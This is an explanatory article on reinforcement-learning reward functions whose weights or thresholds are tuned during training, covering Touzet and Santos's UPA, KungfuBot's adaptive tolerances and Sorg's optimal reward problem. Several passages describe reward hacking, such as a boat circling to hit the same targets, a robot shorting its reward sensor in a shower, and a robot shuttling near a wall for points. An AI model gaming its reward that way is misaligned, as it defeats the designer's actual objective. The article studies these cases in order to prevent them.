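# Reward functions whose weights are tuned automatically during learning, and whether they stay faithful to the designer's aim

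## What is tuned, and why designers do not simply fix the numbers

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. A designer writes the reward function, which is the rule that produces these numbers. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which an agent on a grid receives 10 points for stepping onto the goal and loses 1 point for stepping anywhere else, so the shortest path gives the highest total.

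Few real tasks fit into two numbers. A walking robot should move at the speed its operator asks for, stay level and spare its motors, and designers usually write one term for each of these and add the terms up. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, give the common form as

$$R = \lambda_0 R_0 - \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

where $R_0$ is the main reward (forward speed, say), each $R_i$ is a penalty (how far the body tilts, say), and the $\lambda$s are weights. Other rewards contain thresholds, which decide when a term pays out at all. Touzet and Santos (1998), in *Automatic Tuning of the Reinforcement Function*, gave a mobile robot +1 when its distance readings rose by more than a set amount, −1 when its front readings fell below another set amount, and 0 the rest of the time. Weights and thresholds together are the reward parameters.

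Automatic tuning changes these parameters while the agent is still learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, writes the general form as

$$\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, I_{k+1})$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the reward parameters after $k$ revisions, $I_{k+1}$ for the information available at the next revision, and $U$ for the tuning rule. The agent trains for one stage under $\theta_k$, the tuning rule uses $I_{k+1}$ to compute $\theta_{k+1}$ from $\theta_k$, and the next stage runs under $\theta_{k+1}$. A stage can be one step or an entire training run. The information can be a count of collisions, a success rate, a person's opinion or the output of a language model. The training reward is the reward under the current parameters. Because those parameters change, the same behaviour can earn 10 points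 in one stage and 7 in the next.

### Nobody knows the magnitudes in advance

Designers use automatic tuning because the right weights are hard to choose in advance. One reason is that the terms come in different units. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), the reward for one humanoid robot has a weight of −200 on early termination of an episode, 1.0 on following the commanded speed and −0.00000015 on torque at the knee. Squared torque is a large number before weighting, so a reader cannot tell how much a term matters from its weight alone.

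Most people search for weights by hand. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite walking rewards with as many as 16 terms and 11 distinct hand-picked values, where changing one value may require four more training runs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had arrived at their published driving rewards. All eight teams that described the process had written a weighted sum and then revised its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

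Knox and colleagues could evaluate nine of the published rewards, and seven gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. Even under the reward least tolerant of crashes, a policy would have scored higher by driving than by staying parked if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

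A penalty that looks severe can still be too weak. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and can take either a long, clear route or one that is 4 steps shorter, where it collides on one trip in ten. With a collision penalty of $P$, the short route saves 4 points and loses $P/10$ on average, so it scores higher than the long route whenever $P$ is below 40. If the penalty is 30, which is thirty times the penalty for a step, a robot that learns well will still take the short route and collide on a tenth of its trips.

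Fixing the penalty at a high number such as 1,000 doesn't work, because the robot needs different penalties at different stages of training. Suppose a completed delivery is worth 20 points after deductions for the steps taken, staying parked is worth nothing, and the robot collides on half its attempts early in training. Any penalty above 40 then makes an attempt worth less than zero on average, and the robot may settle on never moving. The penalty should therefore be below 40 early on to keep the robot trying, but it has to be above 40 later to keep it off the short route.

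Knox and colleagues describe the same problem in driving. They suggest starting the collision weight low and raising it gradually to its true value as the policy improves. They add that the true reward should stay fixed throughout, because it defines the task, and that the early leniency should count only as a temporary aid to learning. Treating collisions harshly can stop an agent from learning to avoid them. The simulated robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) receives a penalty at every step and loses a further 0.2 points for each step its tip spends inside a pillar. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode instead, and a policy trained without an additional safety term collapsed to colliding every time.

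How precisely the weights must be set varies by task, and the case for tuning is strongest where reward terms conflict. For a simulated human arm performing pointing and reaction tasks, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, as long as the reward had no effort term. When an effort term was included, giving it too much weight made the agent fail the task. The margin was much narrower for the simulated four-legged robot in Khandelwal and Gupta's *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), where stronger posture penalties improved walking up to a weight of 10 but became destructive at 12.

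Better weights also cannot fix every reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a language model to write rewards for a racing game. When a reward produced a poor driver, changing its weights could nearly always make its scores correlate almost perfectly with those of a successful reward, but retraining with the new weights did not always help.

### The reward sees only what the sensors report

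The calculation above assumed that the robot's bumper registers every collision. If it misses half of them, the average penalty for the short route in the training reward falls to $P/20$, and $P$ must exceed 80 to make the agent prefer the long route. A designer who computed 40 and chose 60 to leave a margin would have set the penalty too low. The designer could not detect the mistake from the reward record, because it omits the missed collisions.

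False alarms matter as well. Let $d$ be the share of collision trips on which the sensor fires and $f$ the share of clean trips on which it fires by mistake. The short route then triggers $0.1(d - f)$ more penalties per trip than the long one, and the break-even penalty becomes

$$P = \frac{4}{0.1\,(d - f)}$$

The simulated sensors in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) detect 99% of events and give false alarms on 1% of non-events. Errors that small would raise the break-even penalty only from 40 to about 40.8. As the false-alarm rate $f$ approaches the detection rate $d$, the required penalty grows without limit, and once $f$ exceeds $d$, raising the penalty pushes the agent towards collisions.

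*CriticHack* (2026) documents a detector this bad. It examined Robometer, a model that scores robot behaviour from camera images, on a task that involves opening a drawer. A success test built on Robometer fired on 73% of real successes and on 89% of the failures in which the robot had acted on the wrong object. In all five of the main training runs against Robometer's scores, both successes and wrong-object failures increased. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success at least as much and did not change the rate of wrong-object failures. With error rates like these, a larger weight on the success test would only reinforce the wrong behaviour.

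Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, explain why systematic errors are harder to handle than random noise. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower the reward averages out over many trials. A systematic error does not, and a learning agent will tend to find the places where the error raises its reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. For the delivery robot, doubling the penalty corrects for a bumper that misses half of all collisions at random, but if the bumper never registers glass doors, no penalty would deter the robot from driving into them.

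Some conditions have no sensor to measure them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, notes that a program can compute the distance to an object from known positions, but cleanliness requires other evidence. A reward built only from measured quantities does not protect the conditions that go unmeasured.

### What the designer wants, what can be checked, and what the agent is trained on

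"Goal" can mean three things here. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, such as parcels delivered promptly and nobody hurt. The training reward is the sum the agent receives, including per-step penalties and bumper penalties. The reference score is a measurable proxy for the intended objective, such as a count of collisions from an overhead camera. The designer keeps it separate from the training reward and uses it to steer the tuning or check the result.

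Khandelwal and Gupta show why the reference score has to be separate from the training reward. In their project, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, adjusted the reward weights of the four-legged robot across more than 70 experiments, and the reference score was the error between commanded and actual speed. Raising the two speed-tracking weights from 7.0 and 3.5 to 8.0 and 4.0 increased the total reward from 153.4 to 174.1, but the speed error also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282. Most of the total came from the tracking terms, and 153.4 multiplied by 8/7 is about 175, so the larger weights account for nearly all of the apparent gain. A tuning rule that aimed at a high training reward could keep raising the weights without improving the robot's performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward.

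A reference score also has gaps. In the same project, policies trained with a second algorithm survived to the end of most episodes by standing still. Anyone who checked only for falls would have thought they had succeeded.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and the intended objective, such that optimising the reward harms the objective. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an agent a high training reward but fails the intended objective. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat race that involved both. The reward function was misspecified because it rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent hacked it by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Knox and colleagues object that the word "hacking" unfairly blames an agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward function. The objection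 is fair, but the term is still widely used.

Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal test in 2022, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this test, a pair of reward functions is hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected total under one reward and lower it under the other. The delivery robot meets this condition. If the true harm of a collision is worth 100 points but the penalty in the training reward is 20, switching to the short route gains 2 points of training reward per trip (4 saved, 2 lost) and loses 6 points of what the designer cares about. The test is strict because one such switch is enough, even if the agent is unlikely to find it.

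Wrong weights are only one reason an agent may not do what its designer intended. Pan and colleagues' classification of misspecified rewards also includes rewards that capture the wrong concept or cover too small a part of the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds cases in which the reward is reasonable but the agent finds a glitch in the simulator, which designers usually fix by repairing the simulator.

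### Four things a tuning rule can aim at

Every tuning rule adjusts the reward's weights to reach some quantity, called the tuning target, and the choice of target largely determines how close the tuned reward stays to the intended objective.

The oldest kind of target is a rate of rewards. Touzet and Santos adjusted their thresholds until the robot received a positive reward on about one step in five and a negative reward equally often, so that it would have enough of both to learn from. In *Dynamic update of the reinforcement function during learning*, Santos extended the adjustment from an initial exploration phase to the whole of learning. This kind of target is meant to keep the reward informative, but whether the reward favours the desired behaviour still depends on the designer having picked the right sensor readings.

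A tuning rule can adjust the reward to raise a reference score. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method called policy gradient for reward design, in which the agent learns from an adjustable reward while the designer's objective stays fixed. The method changes the reward's parameters in small steps, in the direction that raises the agent's score on the designer's objective.

The third target is a limit, which suits designers who know what they will not tolerate but cannot say how many points to deduct for it. *LACONIC* (2026) trains a language model to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping its average answer length within a limit, and a penalty weight adjusts to enforce that limit. In a comparison run in *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), the limit was 2,500 tokens (word fragments), and each update changed the weight by 0.01 times the relative overshoot. An average of 3,000 tokens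 is 20% over the limit, so the weight would rise by 0.002.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong set a tilt limit of 0.2 radians for a 60-kilogram walking robot. With a single penalty, their rule sets the weight on forward speed to one minus the square of the ratio of estimated tilt to the limit. At half the permitted tilt the weight is 0.75, and at the limit it is zero, so the agent then learns only to level itself. In simulation, the method kept violations near zero throughout training. A fixed penalty did too, once the researchers had found a good value by systematic search, so the limit's advantage in controlling violations was that it made this search unnecessary.

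The last target is a judgement of behaviour. People, or another judge, look at what the agent does, and the tuning rule changes the reward until the reward agrees with their choices. The reward can then reflect considerations that nobody thought to measure, but it depends on what the judges notice.

### Adding to a reward, and replacing it

Bahrpeyma draws two distinctions between the methods. One is whether a method keeps the original task reward or replaces it. A method that keeps it adds a further term, called a shaping reward, to guide learning. The robot still receives its 20 points for a delivery, plus a small bonus for getting closer. A method that replaces it uses a learned or generated reward instead, as when developers train a language model on a second model's predictions of human approval. If the task reward is kept, designers can still measure results against it, and some added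 terms have mathematical guarantees, chiefly potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Those guarantees do not cover a replacement reward, which would need its own proof. Designers also cannot check a replacement reward unless they have kept some outside criterion to measure it against.

The other distinction is between changing the rule and applying a fixed rule to a changing state. A penalty of 5 points per metre per second grows as the robot speeds up, but the reward function stays the same throughout training. Tuning would change the 5 itself, for example to 6. Bahrpeyma finds that several methods considered dynamic use fixed rules, including rewards that depend on which step of a plan the agent has reached. Ordinary theory for fixed rewards covers these once the description of the state includes the plan step, but it does not automatically cover a reward whose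 parameters depend on the agent's learning history.

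## Mobile robots whose reward thresholds follow how often they are rewarded

Touzet and Santos wanted the Nomad 200, a wheeled robot, to learn to avoid obstacles. They did not know how large a change in its sensor readings should count as getting clear of an obstacle, or how close an obstacle had to be to count as a collision. The robot had 16 infrared sensors spaced evenly around its body. Each returned 255 when nothing was in front of it and 0 when an obstacle was near, but its 4-bit readings could take only 16 different values.

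Let $S_t$ be the sum of all 16 readings at step $t$ and $F_t$ the sum of the 8 front readings. The reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_t - S_{t-1} > \theta_+ \\ -1 & \text{if } F_t < \theta_- \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two thresholds, $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, are the reward parameters. With $\theta_+$ at 390, the robot earns a point only if its readings rise by an average of 24 per sensor in one step. With $\theta_-$ at 1,150, it loses a point whenever its front readings average less than 144.

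Touzet and Santos argue that the robot needs positive, negative and zero rewards. Without positive rewards, the best score it can expect is zero, and it has no basis for choosing effective actions. Without negative rewards, it can stay in a dead end forever. Without zeros, its estimates of how good each action is would jump at the border between good and bad situations. They therefore looked for thresholds that produce a reasonable mix of the three. They found that when the robot moves at random, raising $\theta_+$ makes positive rewards rarer, until at 1,000 there are none, and raising $\theta_-$ makes negative rewards more common.

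### The Update Parameters Algorithm

Because each relation runs in one direction only, a simple feedback rule can find the thresholds. Touzet and Santos call theirs the Update Parameters Algorithm, or UPA. The designer chooses a desired ratio of positive rewards and another of negative rewards, and the algorithm then repeats these steps while the robot moves at random:

1. Count the positive rewards in a window of recent moves and divide by the length of the window. Do the same for negative rewards.
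2. Check whether either ratio has crossed its desired value since the last update. If it has, shrink the step size for that threshold slightly.
3. If positive rewards are too frequent, raise $\theta_+$ by one step. If they are too rare, lower it.
4. If negative rewards are too frequent, lower $\theta_-$ by one step. If they are too rare, raise it.
5. Store the ratios for the next comparison. Stop when both have stayed close to their desired values for a set number of updates, or when the random phase ends.

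In the experiment, the window was 20 moves and both desired ratios were 0.2, so the target was 4 positive and 4 negative rewards in every 20 moves. Each threshold moved in steps of 1.0, with a shrink factor of 0.99. Suppose $\theta_+$ is 100 and the robot has earned 6 positive rewards in its last 20 moves. The ratio of 0.3 is too high, so $\theta_+$ rises to 101. Suppose the ratio later goes from 0.25 at one update to 0.15 at the next. The algorithm detects that the ratio has crossed 0.2 because the product of the two deviations, +0.05 and −0.05, is negative. The step then shrinks to 0.99, and $\theta_+$ falls by that amount.

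The rule as printed can miss a crossing if the window slides forward one move at a time. The count then changes by at most one per update, so it lands on exactly 4 on its way from 5 to 3. The deviation at 4 is zero, so both products that include it are zero, and the test for a negative product misses the crossing. Comparing each deviation with the last nonzero one fixes this. The shrinking hardly matters over a short run, though, since it takes 69 crossings to halve the step.

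The 20-move window also adds some noise. If moves are treated as independent, even a perfectly placed threshold would produce exactly 4 positive rewards in only about 22% of windows. The other 78% would push the threshold up or down unnecessarily. Touzet and Santos saw the ratios oscillate throughout the tuning phase, which they attribute to the short window and to how unevenly a robot encounters different situations.

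### What the Nomad 200 learned

The thresholds started at 0 and 1,000 and reached 390 and 1,150 after 500 random moves. Touzet and Santos then froze them, and the robot learned for 200 steps using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They then tested the robot for another 100 steps. Positive rewards became more common during learning and negative ones rarer.

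That trend alone would not show much, because lenient thresholds also produce plenty of positive rewards. Touzet and Santos therefore also used the robot's distance from obstacles as a reference score, a measure that does not depend on the thresholds. They compared the tuned pair of thresholds with six other pairs, made by halving or doubling one or both values, and with a robot that moved at random. Only the tuned pair kept the robot further from obstacles than random movement did.

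Two of the six comparisons are weak because they set $\theta_-$ to 2,300, while eight sensors that read at most 255 can add up to no more than 2,040. The condition for a collision was therefore true on every step, even in the middle of an empty floor. Assuming that the robot checks the condition for a positive reward first, as in the formula, every step without a positive reward received −1, and a reward of zero never occurred. Touzet and Santos had themselves argued that a reward without zeros is defective. These two pairs show that the robot learns badly from a broken reward, but they are little evidence of whether 1,150 was well chosen.

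The tuned pair did better in all four remaining fair comparisons. This evidence is encouraging but thin. Touzet and Santos give no error margins, and testing halved and doubled thresholds doesn't show whether, say, 300 and 1,000 would have done as well. They also never varied the hand-picked desired ratio of 0.2. Their method replaces two thresholds with two ratios, which a designer still has to guess. Ratios are easier to guess because they have no units and can be reused on another robot.

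The starting values and the step size matter too. A threshold that moves by at most 1 per update needs at least 390 of its 500 updates to climb from 0 to 390. If Touzet and Santos had started $\theta_+$ at 1,000, it would have needed at least 610 updates to fall to 390, and the random phase would have ended first. UPA can correct a badly chosen threshold only if the step size suits the scale of the sensor readings.

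### The right frequency of rewards can still teach the wrong thing

UPA adjusts $\theta_-$ until a fifth of the front sums fall below it, regardless of what those sums mean. The threshold started at 1,000 and ended higher, so the randomly moving robot was producing too few "collisions", and UPA raised the threshold to count more situations as collisions. In an emptier room, it would have raised the threshold further. The tuned definition of a collision therefore depends on the room in which the robot wandered.

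It can also differ from a collision in the ordinary sense. Suppose the robot drives into a thin post that completely blocks one front sensor and leaves the other seven clear. Its front sum is 7 × 255 = 1,785, which is above 1,150, so it receives no penalty. If the remaining sensors are clear, an obstacle must completely block at least four of the eight front sensors to bring the sum below the threshold.

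The positive reward has a different weakness. It rewards moving away from obstacles but deducts nothing for moving towards them. Suppose the robot stands in the open with every sensor at 255, then drives towards a wall until its front readings average 190. The front sum is 1,520, so there is no penalty. When it backs away again, the total rises by 520 and it earns a point. With the tuned thresholds, it can therefore earn a point every two moves by shuttling back and forth, while a robot that stays in the open earns nothing. The distance measurements suggest that the Nomad 200 did little of this reward hacking in its 300 steps, but choosing a 20% ratio does not prevent it.

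### Tuning for the whole of learning

UPA ran only while the robot moved at random. Touzet and Santos also wanted to use it during learning, but they expected to have to modify it because a robot that is learning changes which situations it meets and therefore how its rewards are distributed. In 1999 Santos and Touzet published the modified version, Dynamic-UPA. They tested it on obstacle avoidance and wall following with the Khepera, a miniature mobile robot, and reported that the experiments supported the method.

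Santos (1999), in the doctoral thesis *Contribución al estudio y el diseño de funciones de refuerzo*, places both algorithms within a general procedure in which the designer translates an ordinary-language description into a reward formula with constraints, then tunes the numbers in those constraints. Santos separates constraints on position, such as how near an obstacle is, from constraints on velocity, such as how fast the readings change. Where the frequency of rewards varies linearly with a threshold, the designer can calculate the threshold without running the robot. UPA handles relations that are nonlinear but monotonic. Santos calls the resulting reward function optimal, meaning optimal for exploration, which is not the same as matching the intended objective.

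Dynamic-UPA is also meant to help a reinforcement learning agent balance trying new actions against repeating the ones that have worked. A moving threshold could plausibly help here. Once a habit earns points too often, the threshold rises, the habit earns less, and other actions become relatively more attractive. This would work even against the shuttling robot. It earns points on half of its moves, so $\theta_+$ would rise and force it to drive closer to the wall for each point. Because penalties are rare, $\theta_-$ would also rise until close approaches were penalized. However, the rule would reduce the reward for a genuine skill in the same way.

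### Noise can supply the desired ratio on its own

Suppose each infrared sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 25, about one and a half of its 16 levels, and that the errors are independent. The sum of 16 readings then has a standard deviation of 25 × √16 = 100. The positive reward depends on the difference between two successive sums. Because each sum has its own error, this difference has a standard deviation of 100 × √2, or about 141.

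When the robot is parked in the middle of the floor, the true change is zero at every step. With $\theta_+$ at 0, noise alone pushes the measured change above the threshold and earns the robot a point on about half of all steps. With $\theta_+$ at 390, which is 2.76 standard deviations, the robot earns a point on only about 0.3% of steps, so a threshold fixed at 390 would screen out nearly all the noise.

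A rule that aims for a 20% ratio would keep lowering $\theta_+$ from there, because 0.3% is far below 20%. It would stop when noise exceeded the threshold on one step in five, which happens at about 0.84 × 141 = 119. The robot would then earn a point on a fifth of its steps while doing nothing, and the recorded ratio would match the designer's target.

For a robot that moves at random, noise of this size would matter much less. If the changes in the Nomad 200's readings were roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 390 that 20% of them exceed would imply a standard deviation of about 463. Noise with a standard deviation of 141 would account for only 9% of that variance. The danger grows as real changes become smaller, and an obstacle-avoiding robot that has learned to stay in the open sees little change from one step to the next. If the tuning continues, the threshold falls towards the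 noise level as the robot gets better at its task.

A designer could prevent this by parking the robot, measuring the noise and setting a minimum threshold. In this example, a minimum of 329 would limit false positive rewards to 1% of steps. The robot would then sometimes fall short of the desired ratio, and the designer would know from the shortfall that little real improvement was left to reward.

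Systematic errors have a milder effect if they affect all sensors alike. Suppose dust makes every reading 10% too low. A front sum of 1,200 becomes 1,080, which would now count as a collision under a fixed threshold of 1,150. UPA would lower the threshold by about 10% too, to 1,035, so the robot would be penalized in the same situations as before. But if one front sensor is stuck at 255, the robot never detects obstacles on that side. Penalties become rarer, so UPA raises the threshold. This makes the robot more cautious about obstacles that the other seven sensors detect, but doesn't help it detect obstacles on the blind side.

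### The standard moves with the robot

Keeping the ratio constant during learning makes the reward a relative standard, like grading on a curve. Suppose the robot improves, so that its front sum seldom falls below 1,150. Penalties become rare, and the rule raises $\theta_-$ to make them frequent again. The robot now loses a point at distances that were previously acceptable. This may help at first by pushing the robot to keep even further away. But the front sum cannot exceed 2,040. Once the robot spends all its time in open space, no threshold gives a 20% ratio, because the robot never loses a point when the threshold is 2,040 or below and loses one at every step when it is higher. The threshold would drift back and forth across 2,040, and the robot would lose points in bursts unrelated to its behaviour.

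The reverse case is more worrying for safety. Suppose a damaged wheel leaves the robot scraping along a wall, with front sums spread evenly between 200 and 600. These are all far below 1,150, so at first the robot loses a point at every step. The rule then lowers the threshold to 280, so that only a fifth of steps fall below it. The robot now scrapes along the wall without penalty on four-fifths of its steps, even though it has not improved.

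The designer also loses a way to track learning. In the 1998 experiment, the thresholds were constant during learning, so a rising share of positive rewards was evidence of progress. If a rule holds that share at 20%, it is the same whether the robot is learning, idling or getting worse, and the designer needs a separate measurement, such as the distance to obstacles, to tell which is happening.

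### A tolerance that can only tighten

A recent method for humanoid robots also ties the reward to the agent's own performance, but it blocks one direction of movement. Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KungfuBot*, trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 23 controlled joints, to imitate kung fu, dancing and other fast movements, many of them extracted from video. At each moment the robot's pose should match the pose in a reference motion. For most aspects of the match, such as joint angles or the position of the feet, the reward is

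$$r(x) = e^{-x/\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the tracking error, usually a squared difference, and $\sigma$ is a tolerance. A perfect match earns 1, and an error equal to the tolerance earns about 0.37.

The robot learns very little if the tolerance $\sigma$ is too large or too small. If the robot could cut an error from 0.02 to 0.01, a $\sigma$ of 0.3 would raise the reward from 0.94 to 0.97, which gives little incentive. With $\sigma$ at 0.001, the reward would be practically zero before and after. With $\sigma$ at 0.02, it would rise from 0.37 to 0.61.

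Xie and colleagues look for the best tolerance $\sigma$ by treating training as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem, which represents ordinary training, is to find the errors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ over the steps of the motion that maximise $\sum_i e^{-x_i/\sigma} + R(x)$ for a given $\sigma$. Here $R$ represents everything else that affects the robot, including physics and the other reward terms. The outer problem is to choose the $\sigma$ that minimises the total error. They find that the best $\sigma$ equals the average error of the trained robot.

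The derivation does not quite support this. It assumes that $R$ is linear, but $e^{-x/\sigma}$ curves upwards in $x$, so adding a straight line to it gives a function whose only flat point is a minimum. The proof treats that point as the maximum that training finds. However, a simpler argument makes the rule plausible. At error $x$, the slope of the reward has magnitude $\frac{1}{\sigma}e^{-x/\sigma}$, which for a given $x$ is largest when $\sigma = x$. A tolerance near the current error therefore gives the robot the strongest incentive to reduce that error.

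Nobody knows the trained robot's average error in advance, so Xie and colleagues estimate it as they go. They keep a running average $\hat{x}$ of the tracking error and update the tolerance with

$$\sigma \leftarrow \min(\sigma, \hat{x})$$

The tolerance starts large and shrinks as the running average of the error falls, but it never grows again. If the average falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then rises to 0.25, the tolerance drops to 0.2 and stays there. Nine tolerances adjust separately in this way. The one for joint position started at 0.3 and ended between 0.026 and 0.036, depending on the motion.

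Xie and colleagues give stability as the reason for the one-way rule, but the rule also keeps the standard from loosening when a robot's errors grow. If $\sigma$ followed the running average in both directions, robots with typical errors of 0.03 and 0.06 would both earn about 0.37, and the reward would have the same defect as a fixed 20% ratio. Under the one-way rule, if a robot's error doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, its reward falls from 0.37 to 0.14.

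The drawback is that the reward can stop guiding a robot whose error grows much larger. If the error triples to 0.09 while the tolerance stays at 0.03, the slope of the reward is about 40% of what a looser tolerance would give. If the error rises tenfold, almost no slope remains. Small fluctuations do little harm. Because the rule keeps the lowest running average so far, random dips will pull the tolerance slightly below the typical error, but a tolerance of 0.027 at an error of 0.03 weakens the slope by less than 1%.

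Tightening a tolerance also changes the balance between reward terms. *MimicX* (2026), which describes another system that teaches humanoids from video, shows that a tolerance acts as a weight when errors are small. In the KungfuBot reward, a term with weight $w$ behaves near zero error like a penalty of $w/\sigma$ on the squared error. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.03 therefore makes accuracy count ten times as much relative to the other terms, including those that limit strain on the motors. Xie and colleagues separately raise penalties, such as those for high torque and jerky actions, from a tenth of their full strength towards the full value, but on a preset schedule that does not depend on the tolerances.

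### How well the adaptive tolerance worked

Xie and colleagues compared their system with two earlier ones that use fixed tolerances, OmniH2O and ExBody2. On easy motions, the average position error of the robot's body parts was 53 millimetres, compared with 234 for OmniH2O and 588 for ExBody2. On hard motions it was 290, compared with 446 and 690, but results varied so much between runs that these differences were not statistically significant. The systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tolerance.

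A second experiment does. It kept the rest of the system the same and replaced the adaptive tolerances with four fixed sets. The numbers are average position errors in millimetres:

| Tolerances | Jabs punch | Charleston dance | Roundhouse kick | Bruce Lee's pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 44 | 95 | 53 | 196 |
| Fixed, coarse | 64 | 119 | 77 | 239 |
| Fixed, medium | 51 | 84 | 63 | 470 |
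| Fixed, near the largest adaptive values | 46 | 87 | 55 | 251 |
| Fixed, near the smallest adaptive values | 49 | 359 | 70 | 158 |

The adaptive tolerances gave the lowest error on two of the four motions. Fixed sets did better on the other two, the Charleston dance and Bruce Lee's pose. The adaptive rule protects against a bad choice of tolerances. Its error was never more than 24% above the lowest for a motion, while every fixed set was at least 50% above the lowest on some motion. The tightest set had the lowest error on Bruce Lee's pose but more than four times the lowest error on the dance. The fixed sets in the last two rows had an advantage that a designer starting from nothing would lack, since Xie and colleagues based them on tolerances that the adaptive rule had already found.

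The adaptive rule takes the reference motion as its standard and does not test whether that motion is sensible to copy. Xie and colleagues therefore filter the motions before training, discarding those in which the body's centre of mass strays too far from its point of support for too long. This check rejected 4 of 10 test sequences, and when they trained policies on the rejected motions anyway, none lasted for more than 54% of the motion on average. The policies for accepted motions carried over well to the physical robot. In ten performances of a Tai Chi sequence, the average error relative to the robot's base was 37 millimetres, compared with 33 in a separate simulator.

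Sometimes a looser tolerance is right because the task has become harder. *PGMT* (2026) trains humanoids to follow reference motions over stairs, slopes and rough ground, where following the reference exactly would stop the robot from placing its feet safely. It subtracts an allowance from some tracking errors before calculating the reward, and the allowance depends on the terrain level. The robot moves to a harder level after a success and back to an easier one after a failure, so the allowance can grow or shrink. Unlike the scraping robot under a fixed ratio, a robot that tracks badly on flat ground cannot get a larger allowance just by continuing to track badly.

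An average error can hide a serious failure even when the tolerance is tight. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a humanoid that was supposed to stand on one leg and lift the other. Its training moved to the next level once the average joint error was small enough. The robot passed with an average error of 0.06 to 0.07 radians, although the hip of the lifted leg was 59° (about 1.03 radians) off target. On a robot with 23 joints, an error of 1.03 radians in one joint throughout a motion adds only 0.045 radians to the average.

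The KungfuBot reward partly guards against this with a separate term for whichever joint has the largest error at each moment. The term's tolerance fell from 1.0 to between 0.33 and 0.43 radians (19° to 25°) during training, so the worst joint was typically still far from its target at the end. *Beyond Reward Hacking* recommends judging the largest error among only the joints that the motion uses, and adding a test of the outcome itself. For the leg lift, this test requires the raised foot to carry less than 1 newton of force for a minimum share of the swing and to reach a minimum height.

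## A foraging agent whose reward is tuned to raise the designer's score

Touzet and Santos tuned their thresholds until rewards arrived at a chosen rate, but a robot can meet that rate while scraping along a wall. A more direct method is to keep a separate score for what the designer wants and adjust the agent's reward to raise that score.

Singh, Lewis and Barto took this idea from evolution in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but animals find food or warmth rewarding because those rewards tend to lead to descendants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues developed a formal framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Sorg applied it in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) to a designer who builds one agent for one environment.

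### The optimal reward problem

The designer has an objective reward $R_O$, such as 1 for each worm that a simulated bird eats and 0 otherwise. The bird itself acts on a different reward, $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The optimal reward problem is to find the parameters that give the designer the highest average objective reward:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = \lim_{N\to\infty} E\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N} R_O(s_t)\;\Big|\;R(\cdot\,;\theta)\right]$$

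Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and the average depends on $\theta$ only because $\theta$ changes what the bird does. The objective reward is the reference score. The problem has two levels: at the inner level, the agent plans or learns to maximize its own reward, and at the outer level, the tuning rule changes that reward to raise $U$.

If the designer's own reward is one of the candidates, the best candidate will score at least as high. Sorg argues that a different reward helps only agents with limited foresight or computing power, because an agent without those limits would already get the highest possible score by maximizing the designer's reward.

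### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sorg's bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid with three corridors that join at their left ends. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors, five or six moves away. If the bird can plan only two steps ahead, every plan it then considers earns zero under the designer's reward, so it has no reason to prefer one direction and wanders at random.

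Sorg solves this by adding a bonus of $1 - 1/c$ for visiting a square, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird's last visit. Returning to a square after 2 steps earns 0.5 and returning after 20 steps earns 0.95, so the bird heads for neglected corridors and comes within planning range of the worm. The designer does not care where the bird goes, but the bird eats more worms when it is rewarded for exploring.

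Limited knowledge can do more damage than limited foresight. In another experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but saw the worm only when standing on it, and its model of the world assumed that it saw everything. Sorg searched for the best weights on eating and on a similar bonus for actions the bird had not tried recently. Converted from his averages per step, the results were:

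| Agent | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Limited bird, designer's reward | about 2 |
| Random movement | 1,200 |
| Limited bird, best reward found | 14,900 |
| Bird that remembers where it has looked, designer's reward | 23,100 |
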